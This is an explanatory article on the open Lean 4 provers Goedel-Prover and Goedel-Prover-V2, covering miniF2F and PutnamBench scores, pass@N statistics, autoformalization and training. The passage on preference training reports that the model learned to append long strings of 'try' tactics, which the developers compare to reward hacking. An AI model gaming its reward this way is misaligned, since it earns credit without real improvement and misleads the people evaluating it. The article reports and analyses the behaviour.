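# Goedel-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2: training, benchmark scores and the case for small open theorem provers

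## What miniF2F and PutnamBench scores measure

Goedel-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 are open language models that write mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose checker verifies every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. A team led from Princeton University, with co-authors at Tsinghua University, Amazon, Meta and elsewhere, released the first in February 2025 and the second that July and August. The second has versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

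The main scores come from the test half of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level and competition problems. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first model proved 57.6% of the test problems with 32 tries at each. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.1% for the larger version of the second model with the same number of tries.

### What Lean checks

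One of the easier miniF2F problems asks for a proof that if a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1. In Lean 4 the problem and a proof of it fit on two lines:

```
theorem product_at_most_one (a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line, up to `:= by`, is the formal statement, a mathematical claim in Lean without its proof. It introduces two real numbers, a hypothesis named h₀ and, after the last colon, the goal. The second line is the proof. It calls `nlinarith`, one of Lean's tactics, which are small programs that try to prove a goal automatically. `nlinarith` assumes the goal is false and combines inequalities until it reaches a contradiction. The square brackets supply one extra inequality, that (a − b)² is never negative. Expanding this gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab, so 2 ≥ 2ab, and the goal follows.

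Most of the mathematics here is in the hint. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) introduced the benchmark in *MiniF2F* and tried this problem with a search program that applied standard tactics in turn. The program failed because `nlinarith` cannot complete the proof without the extra inequality. Their language model supplied a list of hints that included this inequality.

When Lean accepts a proof, the goal follows from the hypotheses, and nobody has to read the proof to check. This guarantee covers only the formal statement. A person has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original exam problem, and people get it wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes a miniF2F problem about cube roots that is true in school mathematics. The formal version is false because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, defines fractional powers of negative numbers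 differently from school textbooks. The paper's authors proved a counterexample in Lean, so no prover could have scored on that problem.

Errors in the formal statements can also raise a model's score. Lin and colleagues first counted eight PutnamBench problems as solved by the original Goedel-Prover, and Lean had accepted all eight proofs. After talking to the benchmark's makers, they found that one statement was mistranslated and cut the count to seven.

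Errors like this are hard to spot in advance. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench* on the Lean community's public chat server, experts there began finding faulty statements the same day. Eric Wieser pointed out that the formal version of one problem gave its triangles an area of zero. Joseph Myers remarked that a formal statement is hard to trust until somebody has also formalized a solution, and PutnamBench came without solutions. Other statements are correct but easier than the original problem, which inflates a score less visibly.

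Both Goedel models use whole-proof generation. The model reads the formal statement and writes a complete proof in one pass, without feedback from Lean. Lean then checks the proof. The main alternative is tree search, in which a model proposes a single step, Lean works out what remains to prove, and the program explores many branches. Goedel-Prover-V2 also has a self-correction mode, in which it revises a failed proof using Lean's error messages.

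### The problems

miniF2F has 488 problems in two halves of 244. One half is for validation, which developers may use while building a system, and the other is for testing. Zheng and colleagues describe the benchmark as Olympiad-level, but the test half is a good deal more mixed than that:

| Source of the test problems | Number |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 20 |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | 15 |
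| American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) | 45 |
| MATH, a dataset of exercises graded from level 1 to level 5 | 130 |
| Custom problems in algebra, number theory and induction | 34 |

More than half of the miniF2F test problems come from MATH, and only about 8% come from the IMO. Geometry and combinatorics are nearly absent because in 2021 they were too awkward to write in most proof languages. Where the original question asks for an answer ("find all numbers such that..."), the formal statement usually includes the answer, so the prover only has to prove it correct. The tactic-only search program, which has no language model, solved 44 of the 244 test problems (18%), giving a baseline for other scores.

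PutnamBench is much harder than miniF2F. Its problems come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada on which the median score is typically zero out of 120. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote its 640 Lean 4 statements by hand, spending roughly 25 minutes on each, and a second person checked every one. Most of the problems are in algebra or analysis, with some in number theory, geometry, linear algebra and abstract algebra. When the benchmark was released, GPT-4 solved one of the 640 problems, with ten attempts at each.

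About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues kept those answers separate from the theorem statements, so a tester can either supply the answer or require the model to find it. They supplied the answers in their own launch runs, which made the task closer to miniF2F's than one would expect from PutnamBench's design.

The number of problems in PutnamBench has kept growing. Both Goedel papers give it as 644. Tsoukalas counted 657 in March 2025, after volunteers had added problems and fixed errors, and UT Austin's *PutnamBench* project page now lists 672. Goedel-Prover-V2's best result, 86 problems solved, is 13.4% of the benchmark its developers used and 12.8% of the current one. Raw counts are therefore safer to compare than percentages, though they can also change when someone corrects a problem statement. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*,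 a commercial system, had solved all 672 problems by August 25, 2026.

### How many tries

Scores on both benchmarks are reported as pass@N, the share of problems for which Lean accepts at least one of N attempts. A model that fails 31 times on a problem and succeeds once gets full credit at pass@32. This is fair, since Lean rejects the failed attempts automatically and a user needs only one proof. But the score depends heavily on N.

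If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, that chance rises from about 27% with N = 32 to over 99.9% with N = 1024, even though the model is no better at mathematics.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | N = 32 | N = 1024 | N = 8192 |
|---|---|---|---|
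| 10% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 27.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 64.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 55.9% |

A benchmark mixes problems from every row of this table and beyond it, so its overall score rises far more slowly with extra attempts than the chance of solving a single problem of middling difficulty. Going from 32 attempts to 3200 raised the first Goedel-Prover's score only from 57.6% to 62.7%, presumably because most problems were either easy for the model or close to hopeless. Still, those five points are more than the gap between many rival models, so comparing one model at pass@32 with another at pass@1024 can rank them in the wrong order.

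Developers choose the N in pass@N themselves, sometimes quite casually. Baksys (2025), in *Kimina Prover Preview*, opened a public discussion of Kimina-Prover, a rival open model, where a visitor asked what the "pass@192" on its PutnamBench score meant. Mert Ünsal, who had run the test, answered and explained how he had arrived at 192. Computing time was short, and he tried 64 attempts and got nine problems, then tried another 128 and got ten, and reported the total.

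N is also a poor measure of how much compute a prover uses. Jason Rute, a participant in the same discussion, pointed out that larger models and models that reason at length before answering use more compute per attempt, and that a tree search can call its model many times and still count as one attempt. Goedel-Prover-V2's self-correction mode similarly counts a first proof and up to two repairs as one attempt, so pass@32 can mean up to 96 proofs sent to Lean.

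### How precise a score is

Each problem on the miniF2F test is worth 1/244 of the score, or 0.41 percentage points, so a one-point lead means solving two or three more problems.

The Goedel papers report pass@32 scores with a margin: 57.6% ± 0.7% for the first model and 88.1% ± 0.8% for the larger V2. Solving 140 of 244 problems gives 57.4% and solving 141 gives 57.8%, so the 57.6% must be an average over several batches of 32 attempts. Zheng and colleagues used a similar method in 2021, running more than N attempts and averaging to get a steadier estimate of pass@N. The margin is probably the spread between batches, which shows how much the score varies when the same model retries the same problems with fresh random choices. For both models, this spread is about two problems. It would also explain why the first model's score at 3200 attempts has no margin, if the team ran the full budget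 only once.

This leaves out a larger uncertainty. If the 244 problems stand in for competition problems in general, then a different 244 of the same kind would have given a different score. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion puts that at about 2 points for a score of 88% and 3 points for one of 58%. (Two models tested on the same problems share much of this luck, so the difference between them is usually firmer than either score alone.)

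### Two versions of miniF2F

The scores of 57.6% and 88.1% come from different editions of miniF2F, so the rise between them isn't quite a measure of progress on a fixed test. Zheng and colleagues wrote miniF2F for an older version of Lean, and several groups have since made their own Lean 4 editions. The Goedel team tested the first Goedel-Prover on the edition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then switched for V2 to the Kimina team's edition, which corrects some faulty statements. There is at least one other edition, a fork also called *MiniF2F*, on which Google DeepMind tested its AlphaProof system. The fork's maintainers removed every statement they knew to be false and strengthened many others.

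Junqi Liu, one of the developers, said in the Kimina discussion that they had fixed five wrong problems in DeepSeek's edition. The switch could have added up to 2.0 points to V2's score, if all five had been impossible before and V2 solved them all.

Ospanov and colleagues give a more pessimistic bound. They checked the whole original benchmark and found 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test half, which limits test scores to 94.7%. Repairing those 13 could therefore add at most 5.3 points. When they gave each model 32 attempts at each repaired problem, the first Goedel-Prover solved four and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved eight, which would add 1.6 and 3.3 points. All of these gains are much smaller than the 30.5-point gap between the two headline scores.

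Ospanov and colleagues ran both generations on the same unrepaired test, again with 32 attempts. The first model scored 58.2% and V2 scored 82.0%. They label the V2 model as having 7 billion parameters, but they must mean the 8-billion version, since V2 has no 7-billion one. V2's developers report 84.6% for that model on the Kimina edition. The difference of 2.6 points, or about six problems, reflects the change of edition, sampling luck and any differences in set-up. If the 32-billion model's score dropped by the same amount, it would be about 85.5% on the older test, and the improvement over the first Goedel-Prover would be roughly 28 points instead of 30.5.

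## How the first Goedel-Prover was trained and what it scored

A language model learns to write Lean proofs from examples, and in early 2025 these were scarce. Lean Workbook, a public collection mainly from the Art of Problem Solving forum, had about 140,000 formal statements, but only 15,700 had public proofs. Another dataset had 107,000 theorems with proofs from Mathlib, but those proofs mostly apply simple steps to advanced concepts, so they are poor training data for competition problems. Problems written in ordinary language were far more plentiful, with 860,000 problems and answers in the Numina dataset alone. Lin and colleagues therefore used language models to translate such problems into Lean and then prove them.

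### From exam questions to formal statements

Machine translation into formal statements is called autoformalization, and a model trained for it is a formalizer. The team built two that write in different styles, because a prover trained on only one style may struggle with others. Both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for writing code. The team trained one on Lean Workbook's pairs of ordinary and formal statements. For the other, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 230,000 Numina problems, and the team trained on the 170,000 translations that Lean could compile. Training the two took less than a day on eight H100 GPUs.

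Each formalizer wrote eight versions of every problem, and each version had to pass two tests. In the compile test, Lean checked the statement for syntax errors, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. In the faithfulness test, another open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the statement with the original problem four times, and the statement passed if the model judged the translation appropriate at least twice. Of the Claude-trained formalizer's single attempts, 76% passed both tests, compared with 46% for the Lean Workbook formalizer.

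For each problem, the team then picked one surviving version at random from each formalizer. Of the 928,000 problems, including 68,000 from a private Art of Problem Solving collection, 760,000 ended up with two formal statements and 123,000 with one, for a total of 1.64 million statements. Adding Lean Workbook's own statements brought the training pool to 1.78 million.

Two favorable votes out of four from a language model is not a strict standard, and the paper's examples suggest what kinds of translation can meet it. One problem says that if f(x) = 2^|x| + 3x² + ax + 1 is an even function, then a = 0. The Lean Workbook formalizer wrote evenness directly as f(−x) = f(x), and the finished prover succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts. The Claude-trained formalizer first defined a property called `IsEven` and then assumed that f has it, and the prover failed all 16 attempts. Lin and colleagues call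 both translations reasonable and attribute the difference to style.

A simpler explanation is that the failed version, as printed, uses a in the formula for f before declaring it in `(a : ℝ) : a = 0` at the end. If Lean accepts this at all, it treats the two a's as different variables. The theorem then becomes the claim that every real number is zero, given that some unrelated function is even, and nobody can prove that.

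The paper's other example of style has a similar flaw. The problem is to prove that if the base-10 logarithm of x is negative, then x lies between 0 and 1. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as that of its absolute value, so x = −1/2 is a counterexample to the Lean Workbook formalizer's version. The prover also failed all 16 attempts at that version. The Claude-trained formalizer avoided this flaw by writing x as a power of 10, and the prover solved its version 5 times. Both failures seem due more to bad translation than to unfamiliar phrasing, which would fit the team's later finding that most of the unsolved statements it sampled were mistranslated.

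### Proving and retraining in rounds

The proofs came from expert iteration, a cycle in which a model attempts many problems, Lean checks the attempts, and a new model trains on the correct proofs. The team started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the leading open whole-proof model at the time, and had it attempt 16 proofs of each statement. When Lean accepted several, the team kept one at random.

The team used these proofs for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on worked examples. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-Base, the version from before DeepSeek's own fine-tuning. The resulting prover attempted the statements in the next round, and the team added its new proofs to the collection. They then started again from the Base model and trained it on the larger collection, so only the proofs carried over from round to round.

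| Round | Machine-translated statements | Of these, solved | Lean Workbook problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140,000 | 72,400 | 20,600 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 161,200 | 24,400 |
| 4 | 882,000 | 425,800 | 25,400 |
| 6 | 882,000 | 443,200 | 27,800 |
| 7 | 1.64 million | 887,700 | 28,800 |
| 8 | 1.64 million | 915,700 | 29,700 |
| 9 | 1.64 million | 928,200 | 30,300 |

Most of the growth in the number of proofs came from adding statements. The set of machine-translated statements stayed the same size from round 4 to round 6, and those two extra rounds of training added only 17,400 proofs, or 4%. The number of proofs doubled in round 7, when the team added translations from the Lean Workbook formalizer. Nearly all of these were second versions of problems already in the set, so the more than 900,000 proofs cover far fewer distinct problems.

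Training took a small share of the compute in each round. One pass over the data took about 12 hours on four H100s. Generating 16 proofs for each of the 1.78 million statements, about 28 million in all, took six hours on 64 H100s. Checking them took another ten hours on 8,000 CPUs, or about ten seconds of CPU time per proof.

### Scores against DeepSeek's prover

The released model, Goedel-Prover-SFT, has 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL is the same size and grew from the same base model, so the comparison between them is mostly about training data and method. These are their miniF2F scores:

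| Attempts per problem | Goedel-Prover-SFT | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 57.6% | 50.0% | 7.6 |
| 3200 | 62.7% | 54.9% | 7.8 |
| 25,600 (4 × 6400) | 64.7% | 58.5% | 6.2 |

A lead of 7.6 points is 18 or 19 problems, well outside the error margins from resampling. The lead also persists across different numbers of attempts. According to the model card from Lin and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-SFT with 256 attempts beats DeepSeek's model with 102,400.

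DeepSeek followed supervised training with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof attempts. Goedel-Prover-SFT scored higher than DeepSeek's model without any RL of its own. It did benefit indirectly from RL, because the proofs that started the first round came from DeepSeek's RL-trained model, but Goedel's own successive provers later produced the great majority of the proofs.

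On PutnamBench, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved seven problems with 512 attempts at each (excluding the mistranslated eighth) and six with 32. This put it at the top of the leaderboard, tied with ABEL, a tree-search system that used 596 attempts, on the number of problems solved. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained a prover alongside a model that invents conjectures for it to practice on. With 3200 attempts, STP solved eight PutnamBench problems and 65.0% of miniF2F, 2.3 points more than Goedel-Prover-SFT scored on miniF2F with the same number of attempts.

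By round 8 of training, the provers had proved 29,700 Lean Workbook problems, nearly double the 15,700 that previously had public proofs. The team released all the proofs.

### Which parts of the recipe helped

Goedel-Prover-SFT did slightly worse than DeepSeek's model on one benchmark, ProofNet, solving 15.2% of the problems against 16.0%. ProofNet's problems come from undergraduate textbooks on subjects such as topology and abstract algebra, and progress on the competition problems in miniF2F didn't carry over to them. In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between miniF2F and ProofNet scores across training rounds and settings, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

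Adding 104,000 Mathlib examples in round 6 raised the ProofNet score from 13.3% to 15.6% and lowered the miniF2F score from 56.6% to 54.1%. That's only about four more problems solved on ProofNet and six fewer on miniF2F, but it fits the negative correlation between the two scores. The team kept the Mathlib data for breadth, though doing so probably lowered its headline miniF2F score somewhat.

The evidence for using two formalizers is weaker. A prover trained on both sets of translations scored 57.6% on miniF2F, against 56.5% with the Lean Workbook formalizer alone and 56.2% with the Claude-trained one alone. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of styles. But the combined set is also much larger, and they found separately that provers improve with more statements. A second translation also gives a problem another chance at a provable version, as the two 0-for-16 examples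 suggest.

The team also tried dividing hard problems into easier ones. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a proof as a series of intermediate claims, and the team discarded its arguments for those claims, which usually had errors in their Lean details. Lean extracted each claim as a separate problem, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL made 32 attempts at each. This pipeline solved 76 of the 244 validation problems in miniF2F. DeepSeek's prover alone solved 158, including all but one of the 76. One probable reason is that the pipeline needed a proof of every claim. If a proof has five claims and the prover has an 80% chance of proving each, it will prove all five only about a third of the time.

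### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After training the supervised model, Goedel-Prover-SFT, the team tried to improve it in two ways. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on a correct and an incorrect proof of the same statement to make the correct one more likely. The team took these pairs from 30,000 problems that Goedel-Prover-SFT had solved between one and four times in 16 attempts.

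The other was an RL method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 proofs of a statement, and each earns a reward r of +8 if Lean accepts it and −8 if not. The method then scores each proof against its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes proofs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team got its best result by using only problems that the supervised model solved in at most half of its attempts.

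| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 3200 attempts | Average proof length | `try` tactics per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.5% | 62.7% | 298 | 1.50 |
| DPO | 60.3% | 64.6% | 486 | 10.89 |
| DPO favoring short proofs | 59.8% | 63.1% | 308 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | 60.5% | 63.1% | 355 | 5.16 |

Both methods scored above 60% with 32 attempts. Another team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar gain in *Leanabell-Prover*. They gave Goedel-Prover-SFT further supervised training and then GRPO, and reached 59.8%.

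The last column of the table shows an odd side effect of DPO. The model learned to end proofs with long strings of `try` commands, which in Lean run a tactic and continue if it fails, applying one standard tactic after another to whatever remained to be proved. Failures don't invalidate the proof and a tactic sometimes works, so training reinforced the pattern. Lin and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which a model learns a trick that earns reward without getting better at the task. They suppressed it by choosing the shortest correct proof for each DPO pair.

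They also say that the habit damages the model's reasoning, but their numbers don't really support this. The DPO model with eleven `try` tactics per proof has the best score at 3200 attempts, 64.6%. Removing the habit lowered the score to 63.1%, which is 0.4 points, or one problem, above the supervised model. GRPO's gain at 3200 attempts was no larger, so the habit and the shrinking gains are probably separate issues.

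Lin and colleagues suggest that the gains shrink because RL makes a model's attempts less varied. During GRPO training, the average reward kept climbing, while the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts leveled off after about 20 steps. The model was getting more reliable on problems it could already solve, but pass@N counts a problem as solved whether one attempt succeeds or several do.

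*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) explains why this matters more as N grows. Suppose training multiplies the chance of success on every attempt by 1.2. If the model had a 50% chance of solving a problem, it now has a 60% chance, but it was already almost certain to solve it within 512 attempts. If its chance was 1 in 512, the single-attempt rate hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. A score measured over many attempts therefore improves only if training makes the model more likely to find proofs it rarely finds.

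Researchers tested GRPO on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a close relative of Goedel-Prover-SFT. For each training problem, they ranked the correct proofs by how likely the model was to write them before training, then checked which had become more likely afterward. GRPO usually made common proofs more likely, but almost never the rarest ones. The trained model did better than the original with up to about 16 attempts per problem, but worse with a large number of attempts.

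To address this, they reduced the reward for correct proofs to which the model already assigned a high probability. This raised scores on their own held-out problems when the model was allowed many attempts. The gain on miniF2F was modest. A model trained this way on 11,000 of the Lean Workbook problems that Goedel-Prover had solved scored 50.6% with 128 attempts, up from 49.2% before the training. For Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues instead used model averaging, which mixes the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from.

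## How Goedel-Prover-V2 was trained and what it scored

Goedel-Prover-V2 is also trained on proofs that Lean has accepted, but it starts from stronger models. Its two versions are based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, open general-purpose models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can reason at length before answering. Given a formal statement, V2 first works through the problem in ordinary language (a chain of thought) and then writes the Lean proof. Together, these may run to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Pythagoras-Prover*, a paper on a rival open model, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured an average of about 18,400 tokens per first attempt on PutnamBench.

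The team trained both sizes in four stages:

| Stage | New training material | Training | Model averaging afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in versions with 7 and 671 billion parameters | SFT | No |
| 2 | Repairs of failed proofs, by the stage 1 models and the 671-billion DeepSeek model | SFT | Yes |
| 3 | New problems from scaffolded data synthesis | SFT | Yes |
| 4 | Hard statements and failed proofs to repair | RL | Yes |

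Goedel-Prover-V2's training began partly with proofs by a model about twenty times the size of V2's larger version. Generating that model's repairs for stage 2 took 144 H100 GPUs.

### A better formalizer

A prover has the most to learn from training problems it hasn't solved. But when Lin and colleagues had people check a sample of unsolved statements from existing Lean datasets, including the first Goedel project's, over 80% were mistranslations. Further attempts to prove such statements mostly waste compute.

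The team therefore trained a new formalizer that reasons before it writes the Lean statement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the first 50,000 translations, along with its reasoning. The team then trained the formalizer in rounds on its own translations, keeping only those that passed compile and faithfulness tests similar to the first project's.

Two of the worked examples in the faithfulness test's prompt conflict. In one, the problem is to find the second x-intercept of a parabola, and a translation that states the answer and asks for a proof is marked as acceptable. In the other, the problem is to find the equation of a line, and a translation is marked as unacceptable partly because it states the answer. Most formal statements in this field include the answer, so the test may well have rejected some good translations.

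The new formalizer correctly translated 228 of 300 problems (76%) from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, while the Kimina team's formalizer translated 161 (54%). These results come from an internal evaluation reported in the model card, Goedel-LM's *Goedel Formalizer V2 32B*, which gives 228 in its text but 226 in its table. Lin's team credits the gain to reasoning, but some of it may come from size, since the card lists 32 billion parameters for the new formalizer and 8 billion for Kimina's.

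### Practice problems at the right level

A prover learns little from problems that it always solves or never solves. Scaffolded data synthesis adds new problems of intermediate difficulty, which the team generated in two ways.

One method starts from a failed proof, which usually still breaks the problem into steps. Some of those steps are sensible smaller problems. The Lean tactic `extract_goal` turns an unproved step into a separate theorem that includes the hypotheses available at that point. The first Goedel project also split up hard problems, but it had to prove every piece to complete the proof. Here each piece is a separate training exercise, so it can be used even if the others fail.

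A step taken from a failed proof may be false, so the team also added its negation to the training set, since the negation of a false statement can still be a usable problem. The hypotheses have to go inside the negation. For example, the false claim that if a = 4, then a is prime has the negation `¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime`, which denies that every number equal to 4 is prime and can be proved with one counterexample.

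The other method works in ordinary language. Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model, first writes a solution to an existing problem. If the prover had failed on that problem, Qwen3-32B writes simpler problems based on the main steps of the solution. If the prover had succeeded, Qwen3-32B writes at least ten variants that are meant to be harder. The prompt suggests ways to do this. For instance, a problem about positive numbers with a + b + c = 1 can become one about positive numbers with xy + yz + zx = xyz. Dividing by xyz gives 1/x + 1/y + 1/z = 1, so the solver has to notice that substituting a = 1/x, b = 1/y and c = 1/z turns the new problem into the old one.

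The new problems then go through several filters. The formalizer translates each one twice, and the smaller Qwen3-8B votes three times on whether each translation is faithful. The pipeline keeps at most one translation. Qwen3-32B then judges four times whether the statement is true and whether it is too easy. To avoid losing hard problems, the pipeline drops a statement as too easy only if all four judgments agree. When the model judges a statement false, its negation goes into the training set. The last step removes exact duplicates, though Leang and colleagues point out that exact matching misses copies with renamed variables.

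It's hard to tell how much the scaffolded problems helped, because Lin and colleagues published no comparison of models trained with and without them. They did test self-correction, RL and averaging separately.

### Reinforcement learning and averaging

For RL, the team collected 50,000 hard statements and 50,000 failed proofs with Lean's error messages. The model had to write a whole proof for half of the training inputs and repair a failed proof once for the other half. It wrote eight answers to each input, and training used only inputs with one to six correct answers. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO, the method the team had tried on the first model. The variant left out group normalization, which can favor answers of a certain length, and penalized answers that ran too long.

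The team also looked into letting the model call Lean as a tool and training it on several rounds of repair. They set both aside because tool calls were difficult for models this small and multi-round training was hard to engineer.

Pass@1 kept rising during RL. Pass@32 leveled off without self-correction, much as it had for the first model, but kept improving with self-correction, probably because the supervised stages had included too few good repairs and the model could still learn more about them from RL.

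Model averaging, the team's remedy for the loss of variety in a model's attempts, follows a simple formula:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters of the starting model, θ for those of the trained model, and α for a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, every parameter moves 80% of the way from its old value to its new one. (The paper once describes α as the starting model's weight, but the formula and the discussion of results both make it the trained model's.)

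The team tried values of α from 0.6 to 0.9. More weight on the trained model raised pass@1, while pass@32 peaked at a value in between. A made-up test with two problems shows how one score can fall while the other rises. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time scores 45% at pass@1 and 52% at pass@32. A model with chances of 70% and 5% scores 37.5% at pass@1 but 90% at pass@32. Averaging therefore suits benchmarks that allow many attempts per problem, and less of it would be better for someone who can make only one.

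### Scores

These are V2's scores on the miniF2F test, in percent:

| Attempts per problem | 8B | 8B with self-correction | 32B | 32B with self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| 64 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| 128 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 256 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| 512 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| 1024 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 8192 | 90.2 | – | 92.2 | – |

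With 8192 attempts, the 8B model scores about as well as the 32B model does with 64 to 128. Increasing the 32B model's attempts from 1024 to 8192 solves only one more problem, leaving about 19 of the 244 unsolved.

Some of the problems behind these scores are easier in Lean than in the original exam. Lin and colleagues found examples while building MathOlympiadBench, a set of 360 olympiad problems. A 1981 IMO problem defines a function f and asks for f(4, 1981), but the miniF2F version requires only a proof of the rule that gives each value of f(4, y) from the previous one. A 1983 problem asks for a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the miniF2F version leaves out the equality cases.

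On PutnamBench, the 32B model solved 43 problems with 32 attempts per problem, or 57 with self-correction. With self-correction and 184 attempts per problem (up to 552 proofs), it solved 86.

The model card that the team posted at launch under its Goedel-LM account on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, gives slightly different numbers. It lists 83.0% for the 8B model, 88.0% for the 32B model and 64 PutnamBench problems solved at pass@64. Its table lists the 86 solved problems at pass@192 instead of pass@184. The 8B model's score later rose to 84.6%, a gain of about four problems. That is more than one would expect from chance given the ±0.6-point margin, so the team may have changed the model or the test set-up. The version that Lin and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same headline scores as their August 2025 paper.

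### What self-correction adds and what it costs

In self-correction mode, V2 repairs a proof by reasoning about the errors and then writing a complete new proof. On miniF2F, two rounds of repair raise the 32B model's pass@32 score by 2.3 points and the 8B model's by 2.1, which is five or six problems for each model.

Lin and colleagues tested which parts of the feedback matter. They extended the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, to 128,000 tokens and allowed up to five repairs. With all the feedback included, the model reached 92.7% at pass@32. Removing Lean's error messages lowered the score significantly, so the model uses them and isn't just benefiting from extra tries. Removing the reasoning from earlier rounds lowered it less.

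Despite the gain, repairs may be a poor use of compute that could go to fresh attempts. The official description seems to understate how much compute they use. Lin and colleagues give 40,000 tokens as the total for self-correction mode, which Goedel-LM describes as a modest increase over the usual 32,000. But Leang and colleagues counted averages of 18,400, 21,600 and 23,800 generated tokens in the three rounds on PutnamBench, or about 64,000 in total. The 40,000 limit probably applies to each round separately, since it is also the size of Qwen3's normal context window.

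Later rounds are also more expensive per token. When a language model writes a token, its attention mechanism compares that token with all the text before it. If the model reads m tokens and then writes a tokens, the number of comparisons is

ma + a(a + 1)/2

The ma term covers the input, and the other term covers the growing answer. The model reads about 8,000 tokens in each of the second and third rounds, compared with fewer than 300 in the first. Leang's team estimates that the three rounds take roughly 174, 404 and 482 million comparisons, so a full self-corrected attempt takes about six times as many as an attempt without self-correction.

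These ratios make it possible to convert 32 self-corrected attempts, which score 90.4% with the 32B model, into plain attempts of equal cost:

| Measure of cost | Equivalent number of plain attempts | Plain 32B scores at the nearest budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs written | 96 | 89.8% (64 attempts), 90.5% (128) |
| Tokens generated | 111 | 89.8% (64 attempts), 90.5% (128) |
| Attention comparisons | 195 | 90.5% (128 attempts), 91.0% (256) |

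By any of these measures, more sampling would have produced all or nearly all of the gain. The table assumes that every attempt uses both repairs. That isn't true of easy problems, but it's about right for the ones that affect the comparison, because self-correction can only add a problem to the pass@32 score if all 32 first proofs fail, and the model then tries to repair all 32.

The attention figure is a rough upper estimate. Leang's team, which has a competing model to promote, warns that the formula ignores many optimizations and doesn't measure running time. Much of a model's other computation grows only linearly with the number of tokens, so each attempt probably takes between 3.5 and 6 times as much computation as a plain one. The token counts come from PutnamBench, and miniF2F problems may need shorter answers.

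Self-correction looks more useful once extra plain attempts add little. With it, the 32B model scores 92.6% at 1024 attempts, which it doesn't reach even with 8192 plain attempts, although the difference is a single problem. The version with five repairs scores 92.7% while writing at most 192 proofs per problem, compared with 91.0% for 256 plain attempts. That is a lead of about four problems, though the model has to read a long history for each late repair.

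The effect of self-correction is harder to judge on PutnamBench, because the team published no score without it beyond 32 attempts. Self-correction raised V2's score from 43 problems to 57, which is a large gain. But Pythagoras-Prover, which makes no repairs, went from 48 problems to 59 when its developers doubled its attempts from 32 to 64. If V2 improved at the same rate without self-correction, it would solve about 53 problems with 64 attempts and 65 with 128, so extra sampling could plausibly match self-correction here too. Leang and colleagues also report that Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 problems with 1024 attempts, using about as much attention compute as V2 used to solve 86 with self-correction. These are different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about self-correction itself.

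When repairing a proof, the model tends to keep its original plan, a weakness that fresh attempts avoid. Leang's team gives the example of a 1966 Putnam problem, which is to prove that the nth positive integer that isn't a perfect square equals n plus the square root of n, rounded to the nearest integer. V2's first proof relied on a flawed chain of lemmas, and its repair kept the same faulty approach, while independent attempts found a valid proof.

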